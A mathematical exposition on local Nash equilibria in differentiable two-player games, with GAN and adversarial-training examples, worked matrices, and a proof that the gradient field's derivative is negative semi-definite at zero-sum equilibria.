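# Local Nash equilibria in differentiable two-player games and the second-order conditions on the payoff

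## Two-player games with differentiable payoffs

A local Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, from which neither player can gain by slightly changing its own strategy while the other's stays fixed. When the players choose from a continuum of strategies and the payoffs are smooth, first and second derivatives can be used to test for such points, much as they help to locate the minima of an ordinary function. Economists and mathematicians have studied these games since the early twentieth century. Machine learning researchers took them up on a large scale after 2014, when they began to train neural networks against each other.

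In the simplest case, one player chooses a vector x to minimize a single payoff function f(x, y), and the other chooses a vector y to maximize it. This game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, each player has its own payoff or cost function, and the players' gains and losses need not cancel. For example, firms that set prices against each other play a general-sum game, since a price war can hurt both.

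### Two games from machine learning

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks at once. A generator G turns random noise z into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator D takes a sample s and outputs its estimate of the probability that s came from the real data. With x for the generator's weights and y for the discriminator's, the payoff of this generative adversarial network (GAN) is

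f(x, y) = E[log D(s)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real data and the second over noise. The discriminator raises f by giving real samples a high probability and generated ones a low probability. The generator lowers f by producing samples that the discriminator takes for real.

This version is zero-sum, but practitioners mostly use another. Suppose the discriminator computes a score a and converts it into a probability D between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. The slope of log(1 − D) with respect to a is −D, which is nearly zero when the discriminator confidently rejects a fake, so a generator that is losing badly gets almost no gradient. The usual remedy is to have the generator maximise log D on its own samples, because the slope is then 1 − D, which is close to 1 in that case. Goodfellow (2017) notes in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the game is then no longer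 zero-sum and no single function describes it. This matters because Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, prove second-order conditions for zero-sum games and warn that the conditions fail for two-player games in general.

The other running case is adversarial training, which aims to make a classifier robust to small malicious changes in its input. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

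min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, s + δ, c) ].

Here θ stands for the classifier's weights, s for an input with correct label c, L for the loss (a number that grows as the classifier does worse), and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. For images, S is often a small box, so that no pixel changes by more than a fixed amount. In the notation above, x is θ, y consists of one perturbation δ for each training example, and f is the average loss. This game is zero-sum without modification.

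### Gradients, Hessians and definiteness

The gradient ∇f lists the slopes of f in each coordinate and points in the direction of steepest increase. In a game it splits into ∇x f, the slopes in the coordinates player x controls, and ∇y f, the slopes in the coordinates player y controls. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of f. Its diagonal blocks give the curvature of f in each player's own coordinates, and its off-diagonal blocks contain the cross-derivatives, which measure how one player's gradient changes when the other player moves.

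In the game with payoff f(x, y) = x² + 3xy − y², each player chooses one number. The gradient is (2x + 3y, 3x − 2y). The second derivative is 2 in x and −2 in y, and the cross-derivative is 3, so the Hessian is [2 3; 3 −2], where the semicolon separates the rows.

An eigenvalue of a matrix A is a number λ for which some non-zero vector w satisfies Aw = λw. A Hessian H is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real. A small step w from a point where the gradient is zero changes the function by about ½wᵀHw. If wᵀHw is positive for every non-zero w, H is positive definite and the function curves upward in every direction. If wᵀHw can also be zero but is never negative, H is positive semi-definite. Negative definite and negative semi-definite matrices are defined the same way with the signs reversed. For a symmetric matrix, these properties depend only on the signs of the eigenvalues.

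The relevant matrix in a game is usually not symmetric, so its eigenvalues alone do not determine whether it is definite. Any square matrix A is the sum of a symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. Since wᵀKw is a scalar, it equals its transpose, wᵀKᵀw = −wᵀKw, and must be zero. The value of wᵀAw therefore depends only on the symmetric part of A.

Consider A = [−2 −3; 3 −2]. Multiplying out,

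wᵀAw = −2w₁² − 3w₁w₂ + 3w₁w₂ − 2w₂² = −2(w₁² + w₂²),

so A is negative definite. Replace the 3s by 300s and the result is identical, although the eigenvalues move from −2 ± 3i to −2 ± 300i. Now take B = [−2 −6; 0 −2]. Both of its eigenvalues are −2, which looks safe, yet w = (1, −1) gives wᵀBw = −2 + 6 − 2 = 2. B is not negative semi-definite. Its symmetric part, [−2 −3; −3 −2], has eigenvalues 1 and −5, and the 1 is the culprit. Negative definiteness does force every eigenvalue to have negative real part, but B shows that the converse is false.

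Mescheder and colleagues mention in a footnote that a non-symmetric matrix can be negative semi-definite and invertible without being negative definite, which is impossible for a symmetric matrix. For example, A = [0 −3; 3 0] is invertible because its eigenvalues are ±3i, but wᵀAw is zero for every w.

### The sign convention

Throughout, x minimises f, y maximises f, and the gradient vector field is

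v = (−∇x f, ∇y f).

Each half of v points in the direction of fastest improvement for its player. For f = x² + 3xy − y², the field is (−2x − 3y, 3x − 2y), and its derivative v′ is the matrix A of the previous example. With this choice of signs, the second-order condition for a local Nash equilibrium is that v′ is *negative* semi-definite.

Many papers use the opposite sign, −v = (∇x f, −∇y f), which gradient methods then subtract, so the condition becomes "positive semi-definite". The two conventions are mathematically equivalent, but applying one paper's theorem to a matrix from another without checking the sign reverses the conclusions. Positive semi-definiteness also appears when each player minimises a cost. For example, *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2025) requires the players' Hessians to be positive semi-definite.

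A less obvious source of error is that papers differ in which player maximises f. In Mescheder and colleagues' zero-sum game, the first player does. Their field still points towards improvement and their condition is still that v′ is negative semi-definite, but this means negative curvature of f for the first player and positive curvature for the second. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, assign the roles as here, so x has the positive curvature in their paper.

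### Convex-concave payoffs

A function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never lies below the graph, and concave if the segment never lies above it. A payoff is convex-concave if it is convex in x for every y and concave in y for every x. For example, the payoff x² + 3xy − y² is convex-concave.

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem for zero-sum games. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists for any number of players when each can randomise over finitely many strategies. Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved that an equilibrium exists when each player's payoff is concave in its own strategy, and that it is unique under a strict form of that condition.

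For these payoffs, every local Nash equilibrium is also global. Suppose (x₀, y₀) is a local Nash equilibrium but some x₁ does better for player x, so that f(x₁, y₀) < f(x₀, y₀). By convexity, the payoff a fraction s of the way from x₀ to x₁ is at most (1 − s)f(x₀, y₀) + s f(x₁, y₀), which is below f(x₀, y₀) for every s > 0. Player x could therefore gain by an arbitrarily small step, which contradicts the assumption. The argument for y is symmetric.

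A differentiable convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, so if the payoff is convex in x, any point where its slope in x is zero is a global minimum in x. The same argument gives a global maximum in y when the payoff is concave in y. Hence, as Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2021) note in *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent*, all stationary points of a convex-concave payoff are global Nash equilibria. Second derivatives are therefore not needed to tell which stationary points are equilibria.

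A convex-concave game may have no solution if the players' strategy sets are unbounded. For example, the payoff x + y is convex-concave on the whole plane, but the player who minimizes over x can always do better by decreasing it. A solution does exist when the strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded, and *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos et al., 2026) adds that methods using only gradients can find it if the payoff is also smooth.

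### How network weights destroy convexity

The GAN payoff has this good structure if one looks at it in the right variables. Let p(s) be the probability of sample s under the real data and q(s) its probability under the generator. Then the payoff is the sum, or integral, over all s of

p(s) log D(s) + q(s) log(1 − D(s)).

For a fixed discriminator, the payoff is linear in q and therefore convex. For a fixed q, it is concave in the outputs D(s) because the logarithm is concave. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to show that the game has a single solution, with q equal to p and D equal to ½ everywhere. They also proved that q converges to p if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and q takes small improving steps.

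In practice, training adjusts weights, and the same paper concedes that its proofs do not apply in that case. In the published NIPS reviews, one reviewer knew of no good parametric models that would make the optimisation convex-concave, and concluded that the result "says nothing about realistic situations". That judgement is harsh, given how well GANs later worked, but it is right about the proof. Goodfellow later agreed, in *On Distinguishability Criteria for Estimating Generative Models* (2014), that the theory does not specify what happens in the non-convex case, and suggested that training might oscillate.

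Averaging two sets of weights does not average the distributions they produce. For example, a generator with a single weight x might always output the number x. At x = −1 it always outputs −1, and at x = 1 it always outputs 1. The average of those two distributions gives each number half the time, but the generator with the average weight, x = 0, always outputs 0. A payoff that is convex in the distribution q therefore need not be convex in the weights, which gradient descent updates.

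The generator's part of the payoff, log(1 − D), need not be convex in the sample x. Suppose the discriminator gives x the score 2x, so that D(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)). Then log(1 − D) is about −0.13 at x = −1 and −2.13 at x = 1, which average to −1.13. If it were convex, its value at x = 0 would be at most −1.13, but it is about −0.69.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, prove the general version of this example. They show that even with one-dimensional data, a linear generator and a linear discriminator, the payoff is concave in the weights of both players, so the generator minimises a concave function. This problem persists arbitrarily close to the equilibrium. In this model the payoff's curvature in the generator's weights is proportional to the square of the discriminator's slope, so it is zero at the solution, where the discriminator is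 flat, and negative for any non-zero slope nearby.

The mechanism does not need a game at all. The function (t − 1)² is convex in t, with its minimum at t = 1. Now let t be the product of two weights, t = w₁w₂, which is what a two-layer linear network with one unit per layer computes from the input 1. The function becomes

h(w) = (w₁w₂ − 1)².

At w = (0, 0) both partial derivatives are zero, and the Hessian [0 −2; −2 0] has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the origin is a saddle. The function equals 1 there, rises along w = (s, −s) as 1 + 2s² + s⁴, and at first falls along w = (s, s) as 1 − 2s² + s⁴. The origin lies halfway between two global minima, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the value is 0.

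The chain rule locates the source of the negative eigenvalue. For a function g(t) with t depending on w, the Hessian in w is

g″(t) ∇t ∇tᵀ + g′(t) ∇²t.

The first term is positive semidefinite because g is convex. The second is the curvature of the network multiplied by the slope g′, which can have either sign. At the origin, ∇t is zero, so the first term vanishes and the second is −2 times [0 1; 1 0]. At (1, 1), g′ is zero, so the second term vanishes and the Hessian is [2 2; 2 2], with eigenvalues 4 and 0. The curvature therefore has the right sign at the true solution, but the Hessian is only semidefinite. Its zero eigenvalue corresponds to the curve w₁w₂ = 1, along which the weights change but the network's output does not.

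Flokas and colleagues call a game hidden convex-concave when its payoff has the form L(F(θ), G(φ)), with L convex-concave and F and G smooth maps from each player's parameters. The equilibrium of L is a natural solution, but the game typically also has many stationary points where the derivative of F or G vanishes, as the derivative of w₁w₂ does at the origin. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) shows that gradient training can still reach an approximate global equilibrium in a broad class of these games. The players are two-layer networks that start from random Gaussian weights and take turns updating. The guarantee requires a payoff with strongly convex terms for each player and a bilinear coupling between them. It also requires hidden layers whose width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which is far wider than in ordinary practice.

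Adversarial training fits the pattern less neatly, because the perturbation passes through the network whose weights the other player controls. Mądry and colleagues call the problem non-convex in the weights and non-concave in the perturbation, and their experiments show the non-concavity directly. They searched for the worst perturbation of an image from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were close together, but the maxima were far apart, and on the straight line between two of them the loss was lower in the middle than at either end, which is impossible for a concave function.

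## The neighbourhood definition of a local Nash equilibrium

Without convexity, a player who gains nothing by a small change of strategy may still gain by a large one. The local definition leaves the large changes out of the comparison. A pair of strategies (x*, y*) is a local Nash equilibrium of the payoff f if there is a number δ above 0 such that

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

for every x within distance δ of x* and every y within distance δ of y*. The left inequality concerns the maximising player: against x*, no nearby y gives a higher payoff than y*. The right inequality concerns the minimising player: against y*, no nearby x gives a lower payoff than x*.

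### Three payoffs

Suppose one player chooses a number x to minimise f(x, y) = x² − y², and the other chooses a number y to maximise it. When y = 0, f equals x², which is lowest at x = 0. When x = 0, f equals −y², which is highest at y = 0. Both facts hold over all real numbers, so any δ works and the origin is a global equilibrium as well as a local one.

Reversing the signs gives f = −x² + y². The slopes at the origin are still zero, but each player is at the worst point available. Moving x from 0 to 0.1 lowers the payoff by 0.01, and moving it to 0.001 lowers the payoff by a millionth. However small δ is, the player choosing x can profit from a move smaller than δ, so the origin is not a local equilibrium.

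The payoff f = x³ − 3x − y² is more interesting. At (1, 0) the maximising player is at its best point, as before. The minimising player gets −2 there, and the difference between any other x and that value factorises:

x³ − 3x − (−2) = (x − 1)²(x + 2).

This is never negative when x is −2 or more, so no move of length 3 or less helps the minimising player, and (1, 0) is a local equilibrium. Below −2 the player does better, with a payoff of −18 at x = −3, for instance, so (1, 0) is not a global equilibrium. This game has no global equilibrium, because the minimising player can always lower the payoff by moving far enough left. The slopes also vanish at (−1, 0), but x³ − 3x has a local maximum there, so the minimising player gains by moving either way.

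### What each part of the definition does

The definition requires only one δ, which may be any positive number. In the last example, δ could be as large as 3. If the payoff is instead x³ − 3a²x − y² with a > 0, the equilibrium is at x = a and δ can be at most 3a, which is only 0.003 when a = 0.001. Both points are local Nash equilibria in the same sense.

Small ripples in the payoff can therefore produce many local Nash equilibria. *Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) mentions the function x² + ε^(3/2) sin(x/ε), a parabola with a fine ripple, as a case where second derivatives at a point may be uninformative about the overall shape. With ε = 0.0001, the ripple's amplitude is one millionth, but the function has sixteen local minima, all within 0.005 of zero. Subtracting y² gives a payoff for which each of these minima, paired with y = 0, is a local Nash equilibrium.

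The order of the quantifiers matters as well. The definition requires a single δ that serves every nearby x, and checking one direction at a time is not the same thing. Suppose the minimising player controls two numbers and the payoff is

(x₂ − x₁²)(x₂ − 3x₁²) − y².

The payoff rises at first as x moves away from the origin along any straight line. But along the curve x₂ = 2x₁² the payoff is −x₁⁴, which is negative at points arbitrarily close to the origin. On each line the payoff stays positive up to some distance from the origin, and that distance shrinks towards zero as the lines flatten, so no single δ works for every line.

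Each inequality changes only one player's strategy, so the definition does not compare the equilibrium value with f(x, y) when both strategies change. A joint move cannot help both players in a zero-sum game, but it can in a general-sum game. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (Ratliff, Burden and Sastry, 2014) gives an example in which Betty and Sue occupy adjoining rooms and choose numbers u₁ and u₂. Betty's cost is u₁²/2 − u₁u₂ and Sue's is u₂²/2 − u₁u₂, where the squares stand for energy use and the product for heat passing between the rooms. Each player's best reply is to copy the other, so every point with u₁ = u₂ is an equilibrium. Each player's cost is −½ at (1, 1) and −2 at (2, 2), so both gain if they move together from the first point to the second. If Betty moves alone to (2, 1), her cost rises to 0.

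A player may change all of its own coordinates at once. For example, the cost w₁² + w₂² − 3w₁w₂ is 0 at the origin. Changing w₁ alone or w₂ alone raises it, but setting both to a small t ≠ 0 lowers it to −t². The origin is therefore an equilibrium if two players who share this cost control one number each, but not if one player controls both. The generator in a GAN is one player, so at a local Nash equilibrium no small change to its weights, even to all of them at once, can lower its cost.

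The definition does not use derivatives. The payoff |x| − |y| has a local equilibrium at the origin, where it is not differentiable in either variable. Kinks like this are common in practice because many neural networks use units that output the larger of 0 and their input. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) states the definition for any number of players and assumes only that the payoffs are continuous. Derivatives are used later to test whether a point satisfies the inequalities.

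### One radius or two open sets

Jin and colleagues use the common δ given above. Ratliff and colleagues instead ask for one open set per player, W₁ around x* and W₂ around y*, such that neither player can do better within its own set. (An open set contains, along with each of its points, everything sufficiently close to that point.)

The definition with a common radius δ is equivalent to the one with separate open neighbourhoods W₁ and W₂. Given a common δ, let W₁ be the set of all x closer than δ to x*, and W₂ the set of all y closer than δ to y*. Both sets are open, and the inequalities hold on them. Conversely, given W₁ and W₂, there are distances r₁ and r₂ such that W₁ contains every x within r₁ of x* and W₂ contains every y within r₂ of y*. Let δ be the smaller of r₁ and r₂. Both inequalities still hold, because reducing one player's radius leaves fewer of that player's deviations to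 check and doesn't affect the other player's inequality, which keeps the opponent's strategy fixed.

Mescheder and colleagues require the equilibrium condition to hold in a neighbourhood of the joint point (x*, y*). This third wording is equivalent to the others, because the x for which (x, y*) lies in that neighbourhood form an open set around x*, and likewise for y.

Open sets are more convenient when there is no natural distance between strategies. Ratliff and colleagues allow strategies in curved spaces, such as the circle of angles a joint can take, and strategies that are whole functions of time, which arise in managing a building's energy use. Open sets also let the two players have neighbourhoods of different shapes. In the cubic example, W₁ can be everything above −2 and W₂ the whole line, whereas a common δ cannot exceed 3. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous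 Games* (2020) includes the sets in the term, as a local Nash equilibrium "on W₁ × W₂".

With finitely many coordinates, the choice of distance does not affect whether a point is a local Nash equilibrium, as *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) points out for the same definition. The choice can change δ considerably, however. If a player with a million weights cannot gain from any change of Euclidean length up to δ, then the player cannot gain from changing each weight by at most δ/1000 either, but a larger limit per weight may not work.

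When the strategy sets have boundaries, Zhang and colleagues and Kosohorská and colleagues both compare a strategy only with neighbours inside the set. For example, if both players must choose from the interval [0, 1], the payoff x − y has an equilibrium at (0, 0), although neither partial derivative is zero there, because each player could improve only by going below 0.

An algorithm for finding local Nash equilibria needs numerical thresholds for "nearby" and "better". *The Computational Complexity of Avoiding Strict Saddle Points in Constrained Optimization* (2026) defines them for two players who minimise the same cost. At an (ε, r)-local equilibrium, neither player can lower the cost by more than ε with a move of at most r. If r is tiny compared with ε, every point of a smooth cost qualifies, because no move that short changes the cost by as much as ε. The paper sets ε proportional to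 r^(2+γ), which for positive γ shrinks faster than r². At a local maximum of a player's cost with curvature −a, a step of length r lowers the cost by about ar²/2. This exceeds ε for small r, so the definition correctly excludes the maximum.

### Strict and global equilibria

The equilibrium is global if the inequalities hold for all strategies. In the open-set definition, this means that W₁ and W₂ are the players' entire strategy sets.

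A local Nash equilibrium is strict if each player does worse by switching alone to any other strategy in its neighbourhood. The origin is a strict equilibrium of x² − y². It is a non-strict equilibrium of xy, because the payoff stays at 0 whichever player moves alone. If f is constant, every point is a non-strict equilibrium.

A strict local Nash equilibrium need not be isolated. In the game of Betty and Sue, every equilibrium is strict, but the equilibria fill a line. *Local Nash Equilibria are Isolated, Strict Local Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that in almost all zero-sum games, local Nash equilibria are both strict and isolated.

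Papers use "strict" differently. Jin and colleagues reserve it for stationary points where the payoff has strictly positive curvature in x and strictly negative curvature in y. Ratliff and colleagues call those points differential Nash equilibria and use "strict" when the inequalities in the definition are strict, as here. The payoff x⁴ − y⁴ has an equilibrium at the origin that is strict only in the second sense, because all the payoff's second derivatives are zero there.

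### Two meanings of "saddle point"

In optimisation, a saddle point is a point where all slopes are zero but that is neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. Cipolla, Stein and Zemkoho (2026) use the term this way in *A single loop method for quadratic minmax optimization*, although they study a min-max problem, because they treat x and y as one joint variable. In game theory and much of convex optimisation, a saddle point is a pair that satisfies the two-sided inequality, as in *Disciplined Saddle Programming* (2023). Zhang and colleagues accordingly call a local Nash equilibrium a "local saddle".

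Neither meaning of "saddle point" includes the other. The origin is a saddle of −x² + y² in the optimisation sense but not in the game sense. For f = x², which does not depend on y, the origin satisfies the two-sided inequality but is a local minimum of f, so it is a saddle only in the game sense. The difference matters in practice because people who train a single network usually want to escape saddle points, while people who solve games look for them. In *Local Saddle Point Optimization*, Adolphs, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) try to separate the two by calling saddles with the right min-max structure "locally optimal", and add in a footnote that game theorists call these local Nash equilibria.

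Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, describe an alignment condition that requires the payoff to curve upward in the minimising player's variables and downward in the maximising player's. They call every local Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum game a special saddle point. This is right when the curvature is strict but can fail otherwise, as with f = x².

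The alignment need not be exact. Turn the surface x² − y² through an angle φ about its vertical axis, and the payoff becomes

cos 2φ (x² − y²) + 2 sin 2φ xy.

Rotation matters to the players, although an optimiser sees the same saddle at every angle. When one player moves alone from the origin, only the first term changes, so the origin is a strict equilibrium for every angle below 45°. At 45° the payoff is 2xy, and the origin is an equilibrium only because a player who moves alone gets the same payoff. Just past 45° each player gains by moving away alone, and at 90° the payoff is −x² + y². The earlier example x² + 3xy − y² is this saddle, scaled and rotated by about 28°.

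### Why authors settle for a local notion

Ratliff and colleagues defend the local definition partly because people and machines with limited foresight look for the best strategies nearby, so a definition that assumes they search every strategy describes them badly. Mazumdar and colleagues go further, saying that a local equilibrium is the best that non-cooperative players can hope for when the payoff is unrestricted. That holds for players who follow their gradients in small steps, but a player willing to try distant strategies could discover with a single evaluation of the payoff that x = −3 beats x = 1 in the cubic game.

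The more common argument is that global equilibria are too hard to find. Minimising an arbitrary function is the special case in which y does not affect the payoff, and Jin and colleagues note that this problem is already NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast general method. Adolphs and colleagues call the global search computationally infeasible, and Schäfer and Anandkumar hope instead for a "good" local equilibrium. Even confirming that a given point is a global equilibrium requires checking an inequality over an entire strategy space, which Ratliff and colleagues regard as generally intractable. Local equilibria are easier to check because derivatives at a point can often determine how the payoff behaves nearby. Restricting the definition to a small neighbourhood would not be enough by itself, since the neighbourhood still contains infinitely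 many points.

The price is higher than the word "local" suggests. In a zero-sum game all global equilibria have the same payoff. If (x*, y*) and (x′, y′) are both global, then

f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x′, y*) ≤ f(x′, y′) ≤ f(x*, y′) ≤ f(x*, y*),

so all five values are equal. Local equilibria have no such property. The sixteen in the rippled parabola all have different payoffs, and the definition gives no reason to prefer one to another.

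In adversarial training, an attacker at a local equilibrium cannot increase the loss by slightly adjusting its current perturbation, but a quite different perturbation of the same image might still fool the classifier. Mądry and colleagues found similar losses at separate maxima, which is reassuring, but the definition does not guarantee this. Jin and colleagues also object to the local Nash equilibrium because one player moves first in adversarial training and in GANs, while a Nash equilibrium treats the players as moving at the same time.

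## Why the vector field's derivative is negative semi-definite at a local Nash equilibrium

The definition of a local Nash equilibrium compares a point with infinitely many nearby strategies. If the payoff is smooth, every local Nash equilibrium satisfies two conditions that involve only derivatives at that point. The gradient vector field v is zero there, and its derivative v′ is negative semi-definite. The proof derives conditions from each player's problem separately and then combines them in one matrix.

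### One player at a time

Suppose (x*, y*) is a local Nash equilibrium. By definition, x* is a local minimum of g(x) = f(x, y*), the payoff with y held at y*, and y* is a local maximum of h(y) = f(x*, y). The usual calculus conditions for a local minimum and maximum therefore apply to g and h.

Move x from x* by a small distance t along a direction u. If f is differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

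g(x* + tu) = g(x*) + t ∇x f·u + o(t),

where o(t) is an error that shrinks faster than t, and the gradient is the one at (x*, y*). Now choose u = −∇x f. The payoff changes by −t|∇x f|² + o(t), which is negative for small t unless the gradient is zero. Player x would then gain by a tiny step, which contradicts the assumption, so ∇x f = 0. Player y could gain by stepping along +∇y f, so ∇y f = 0 as well. Hence v = 0.

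With the gradient gone, the second-order term decides the outcome. Write f_xx for the matrix of second derivatives in x's own coordinates. Then

g(x* + tu) = g(x*) + ½t² uᵀf_xx u + o(t²).

If uᵀf_xx u were −c for some positive c, a small step tu would change the payoff by about −ct²/2, and player x would gain. This can't happen at a local Nash equilibrium, so uᵀf_xx u is at least 0 for every u, which means f_xx is positive semi-definite. The same argument with the signs reversed shows f_yy is negative semi-definite.

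The proof only examines straight lines through the point, which is enough because a single line along which a player gains rules the point out as an equilibrium. Checking lines would not be enough to prove that a point is an equilibrium. For example, the earlier payoff (x₂ − x₁²)(x₂ − 3x₁²) − y² rises along every line in x but falls along a parabola. Jin and colleagues state the two results separately because the first needs f to be differentiable only once.

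### The cross terms cancel

Differentiating v = (−∇x f, ∇y f) gives

v′ = [−f_xx  −f_xy; f_yx  f_yy].

The block f_xy has a row for each coordinate of x and a column for each coordinate of y, and f_yx is its transpose. Split a vector w into the part a that belongs to x and the part b that belongs to y. Then

wᵀv′w = −aᵀf_xx a − aᵀf_xy b + bᵀf_yx a + bᵀf_yy b.

The third term is a single number, so it equals its own transpose, aᵀf_xy b, and cancels the second. This leaves

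wᵀv′w = −aᵀf_xx a + bᵀf_yy b.

At a local Nash equilibrium neither term is positive, so v′ is negative semi-definite.

The cross terms in wᵀv′w cancel because the game is zero-sum. When both players move, the interaction between their moves changes the payoff by about aᵀf_xy b, which one player gains and the other loses. In the Hessian of f, the two cross terms have the same sign and add up to 2aᵀf_xy b, so the interaction affects the definiteness of the Hessian but not that of v′. *A Low-Rank Symplectic Gradient Adjustment Method for Computing Nash Equilibria* reaches the same conclusion by splitting v′ into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The cross-derivatives all fall into the antisymmetric part, which contributes nothing to wᵀv′w.

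The formula also proves the converse, since setting b = 0 isolates f_xx and setting a = 0 isolates f_yy. So v′ is negative semi-definite exactly when both players' own curvature conditions hold, meaning f_xx is positive semi-definite and f_yy is negative semi-definite. The same holds with "definite" throughout. This is Lemma 1 of Mescheder and colleagues. The matrix form is still useful because the eigenvalues of v′, which do depend on the cross-derivatives, govern gradient training near the point.

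Their Corollary 2 applies the lemma to equilibria. In a zero-sum game, v′ is negative semi-definite at every local Nash equilibrium. Conversely, a stationary point where v′ is negative definite is a local Nash equilibrium. The corollary is not an "if and only if" because the converse assumes negative definiteness, which is stronger than semi-definiteness.

The first player maximises f in that paper, so we have to replace its f with −f to compare signs. The paper's field and its derivative then match v and v′ entry by entry.

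The corollary is correct, but their proof wrongly concludes that v′ is "negative definite" at an equilibrium, when only negative semi-definiteness follows. For example, the payoff xy has an equilibrium at the origin, where v′ = [0 −1; 1 0] and wᵀv′w = 0 for every w.

### Applying the test

Take f = x² + 3xy − 2y², where each player controls one number. The field is v = (−2x − 3y, 3x − 4y). It vanishes only at the origin, because the first component requires x = −1.5y and the second then becomes −8.5y. The derivative is

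v′ = [−2 −3; 3 −4].

For w = (2, −1), v′w is (−1, 10), so wᵀv′w = −2 − 10 = −12. The general formula for w = (a, b) is wᵀv′w = −2a² − 4b², which also gives −12 here. Since −2a² − 4b² is never positive, v′ is negative semi-definite at the origin. The Hessian of the same payoff, [2 3; 3 −4], is indefinite, since its quadratic form is 4 at w = (1, 1) and −8 at w = (1, −1).

The condition can rule out stationary points. The payoff x³ − 3x − y² has two, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and its v′ is [−6x 0; 0 −2]. At (1, 0), the local equilibrium, the diagonal entries are −6 and −2, so v′ is negative definite. At (−1, 0) the first entry is 6, so wᵀv′w = 6 for w = (1, 0) and the point cannot be a local equilibrium.

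For the saddle x² − y² rotated by an angle φ, wᵀv′w = −2 cos 2φ (a² + b²), where w = (a, b). This is negative for φ below 45°, zero at 45° and positive just beyond, so v′ stops being negative semi-definite at the same angle where the origin stops being an equilibrium.

If the payoff is smooth and convex-concave, v′ is negative semi-definite everywhere. In general, v′ is guaranteed to be negative semi-definite only at the equilibrium, and the property can fail arbitrarily close by. For example, the payoff f = −x²y² − y² has an equilibrium at the origin, since f is 0 for every x when y = 0. At the origin, v′ is [0 0; 0 −2]. At (0, 0.1), f_xx is −0.02, so the first diagonal entry of v′ is +0.02. The linear GAN studied by Nagarajan and Kolter behaves in the same way.

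### Costs that do not sum to zero

Suppose instead that player x minimises a cost c₁(x, y) and player y minimises a separate cost c₂(x, y). The field of fastest improvement is v = (−∇x c₁, −∇y c₂), and the same calculation gives

wᵀv′w = −aᵀ(c₁)_xx a − bᵀ(c₂)_yy b − aᵀ(c₁ + c₂)_xy b.

The last term contains the cross-derivatives of the sum of the costs. In a zero-sum game that sum is zero, so the term disappears. In other games it can outweigh the other two terms.

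The game of Betty and Sue, the two neighbours who share heat, provides a counterexample after a small change. Ratliff and colleagues put a coefficient on the product in Betty's cost to break the symmetry between the players. Set it to 3, so that Betty's cost is u₁²/2 − 3u₁u₂ and Sue's is u₂²/2 − u₁u₂. If Sue plays 0, Betty's cost is u₁²/2, which is lowest only at 0, and the same goes for Sue if Betty plays 0. The origin is therefore a strict equilibrium, and a global one. But

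v′ = [−1 3; 1 −1],

and for w = (1, 1), v′w is (2, 0), so wᵀv′w = 2. The vector w describes a joint move. If both players go to 0.1, Betty's cost falls to −0.025 and Sue's to −0.005. Neither could gain alone.

Replacing the coefficient 3 with a general k gives wᵀv′w = −w₁² + (k + 1)w₁w₂ − w₂², which is never positive exactly when −3 ≤ k ≤ 1. The original game has k = 1, the upper end of this range. So v′ can be negative semi-definite in a game that is not zero-sum, but being at an equilibrium does not guarantee it.

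At k = −1 the cross terms cancel, even though the costs add up to (u₁² + u₂²)/2 rather than to zero. They cancel whenever the sum of the costs has no cross-derivative. A common case in machine learning is a zero-sum game in which each player adds a penalty on the size of its own weights. The game is then no longer zero-sum, but the sum of the costs is a function of x plus a function of y, so v′ is still negative semi-definite at every interior local equilibrium.

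Rescaling one player's payoff, however, can break the condition without changing the game in any meaningful way. If we multiply player y's payoff by 10 in the example f = x² + 3xy − 2y², both players rank their options as before, so the equilibrium is the same. But the matrix becomes M = [−2 −3; 30 −40], which is not negative semi-definite, since wᵀMw = 6 for w = (2, 1). The same matrix arises from differentiating the update of a training run in which the maximising player's learning rate is ten times the other player's.

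The property can also fail with three players. If we keep Betty's and Sue's costs and add a landlord whose cost is minus their total, whatever the landlord does, then the three costs sum to zero and the origin is still an equilibrium, but w = (1, 1, 0) still gives 2. So the cancellation depends on the game being both two-player and zero-sum.

The conditions on the individual players hold in all these games because the proof treats each player separately. Ratliff and colleagues prove them for any number of players. They also allow strategies that are not ordinary vectors, so they first describe each player's strategies by ordinary coordinates near the equilibrium and then apply the standard results on minima. Foglia, Colao and Borzì (2026), in *MultiLRSGA*, state the same conditions for any number of players: the joint gradient is zero, and each player's cost has a positive semi-definite second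 derivative in that player's own strategy. In a general-sum game, the right test is to check each of these second derivatives separately.

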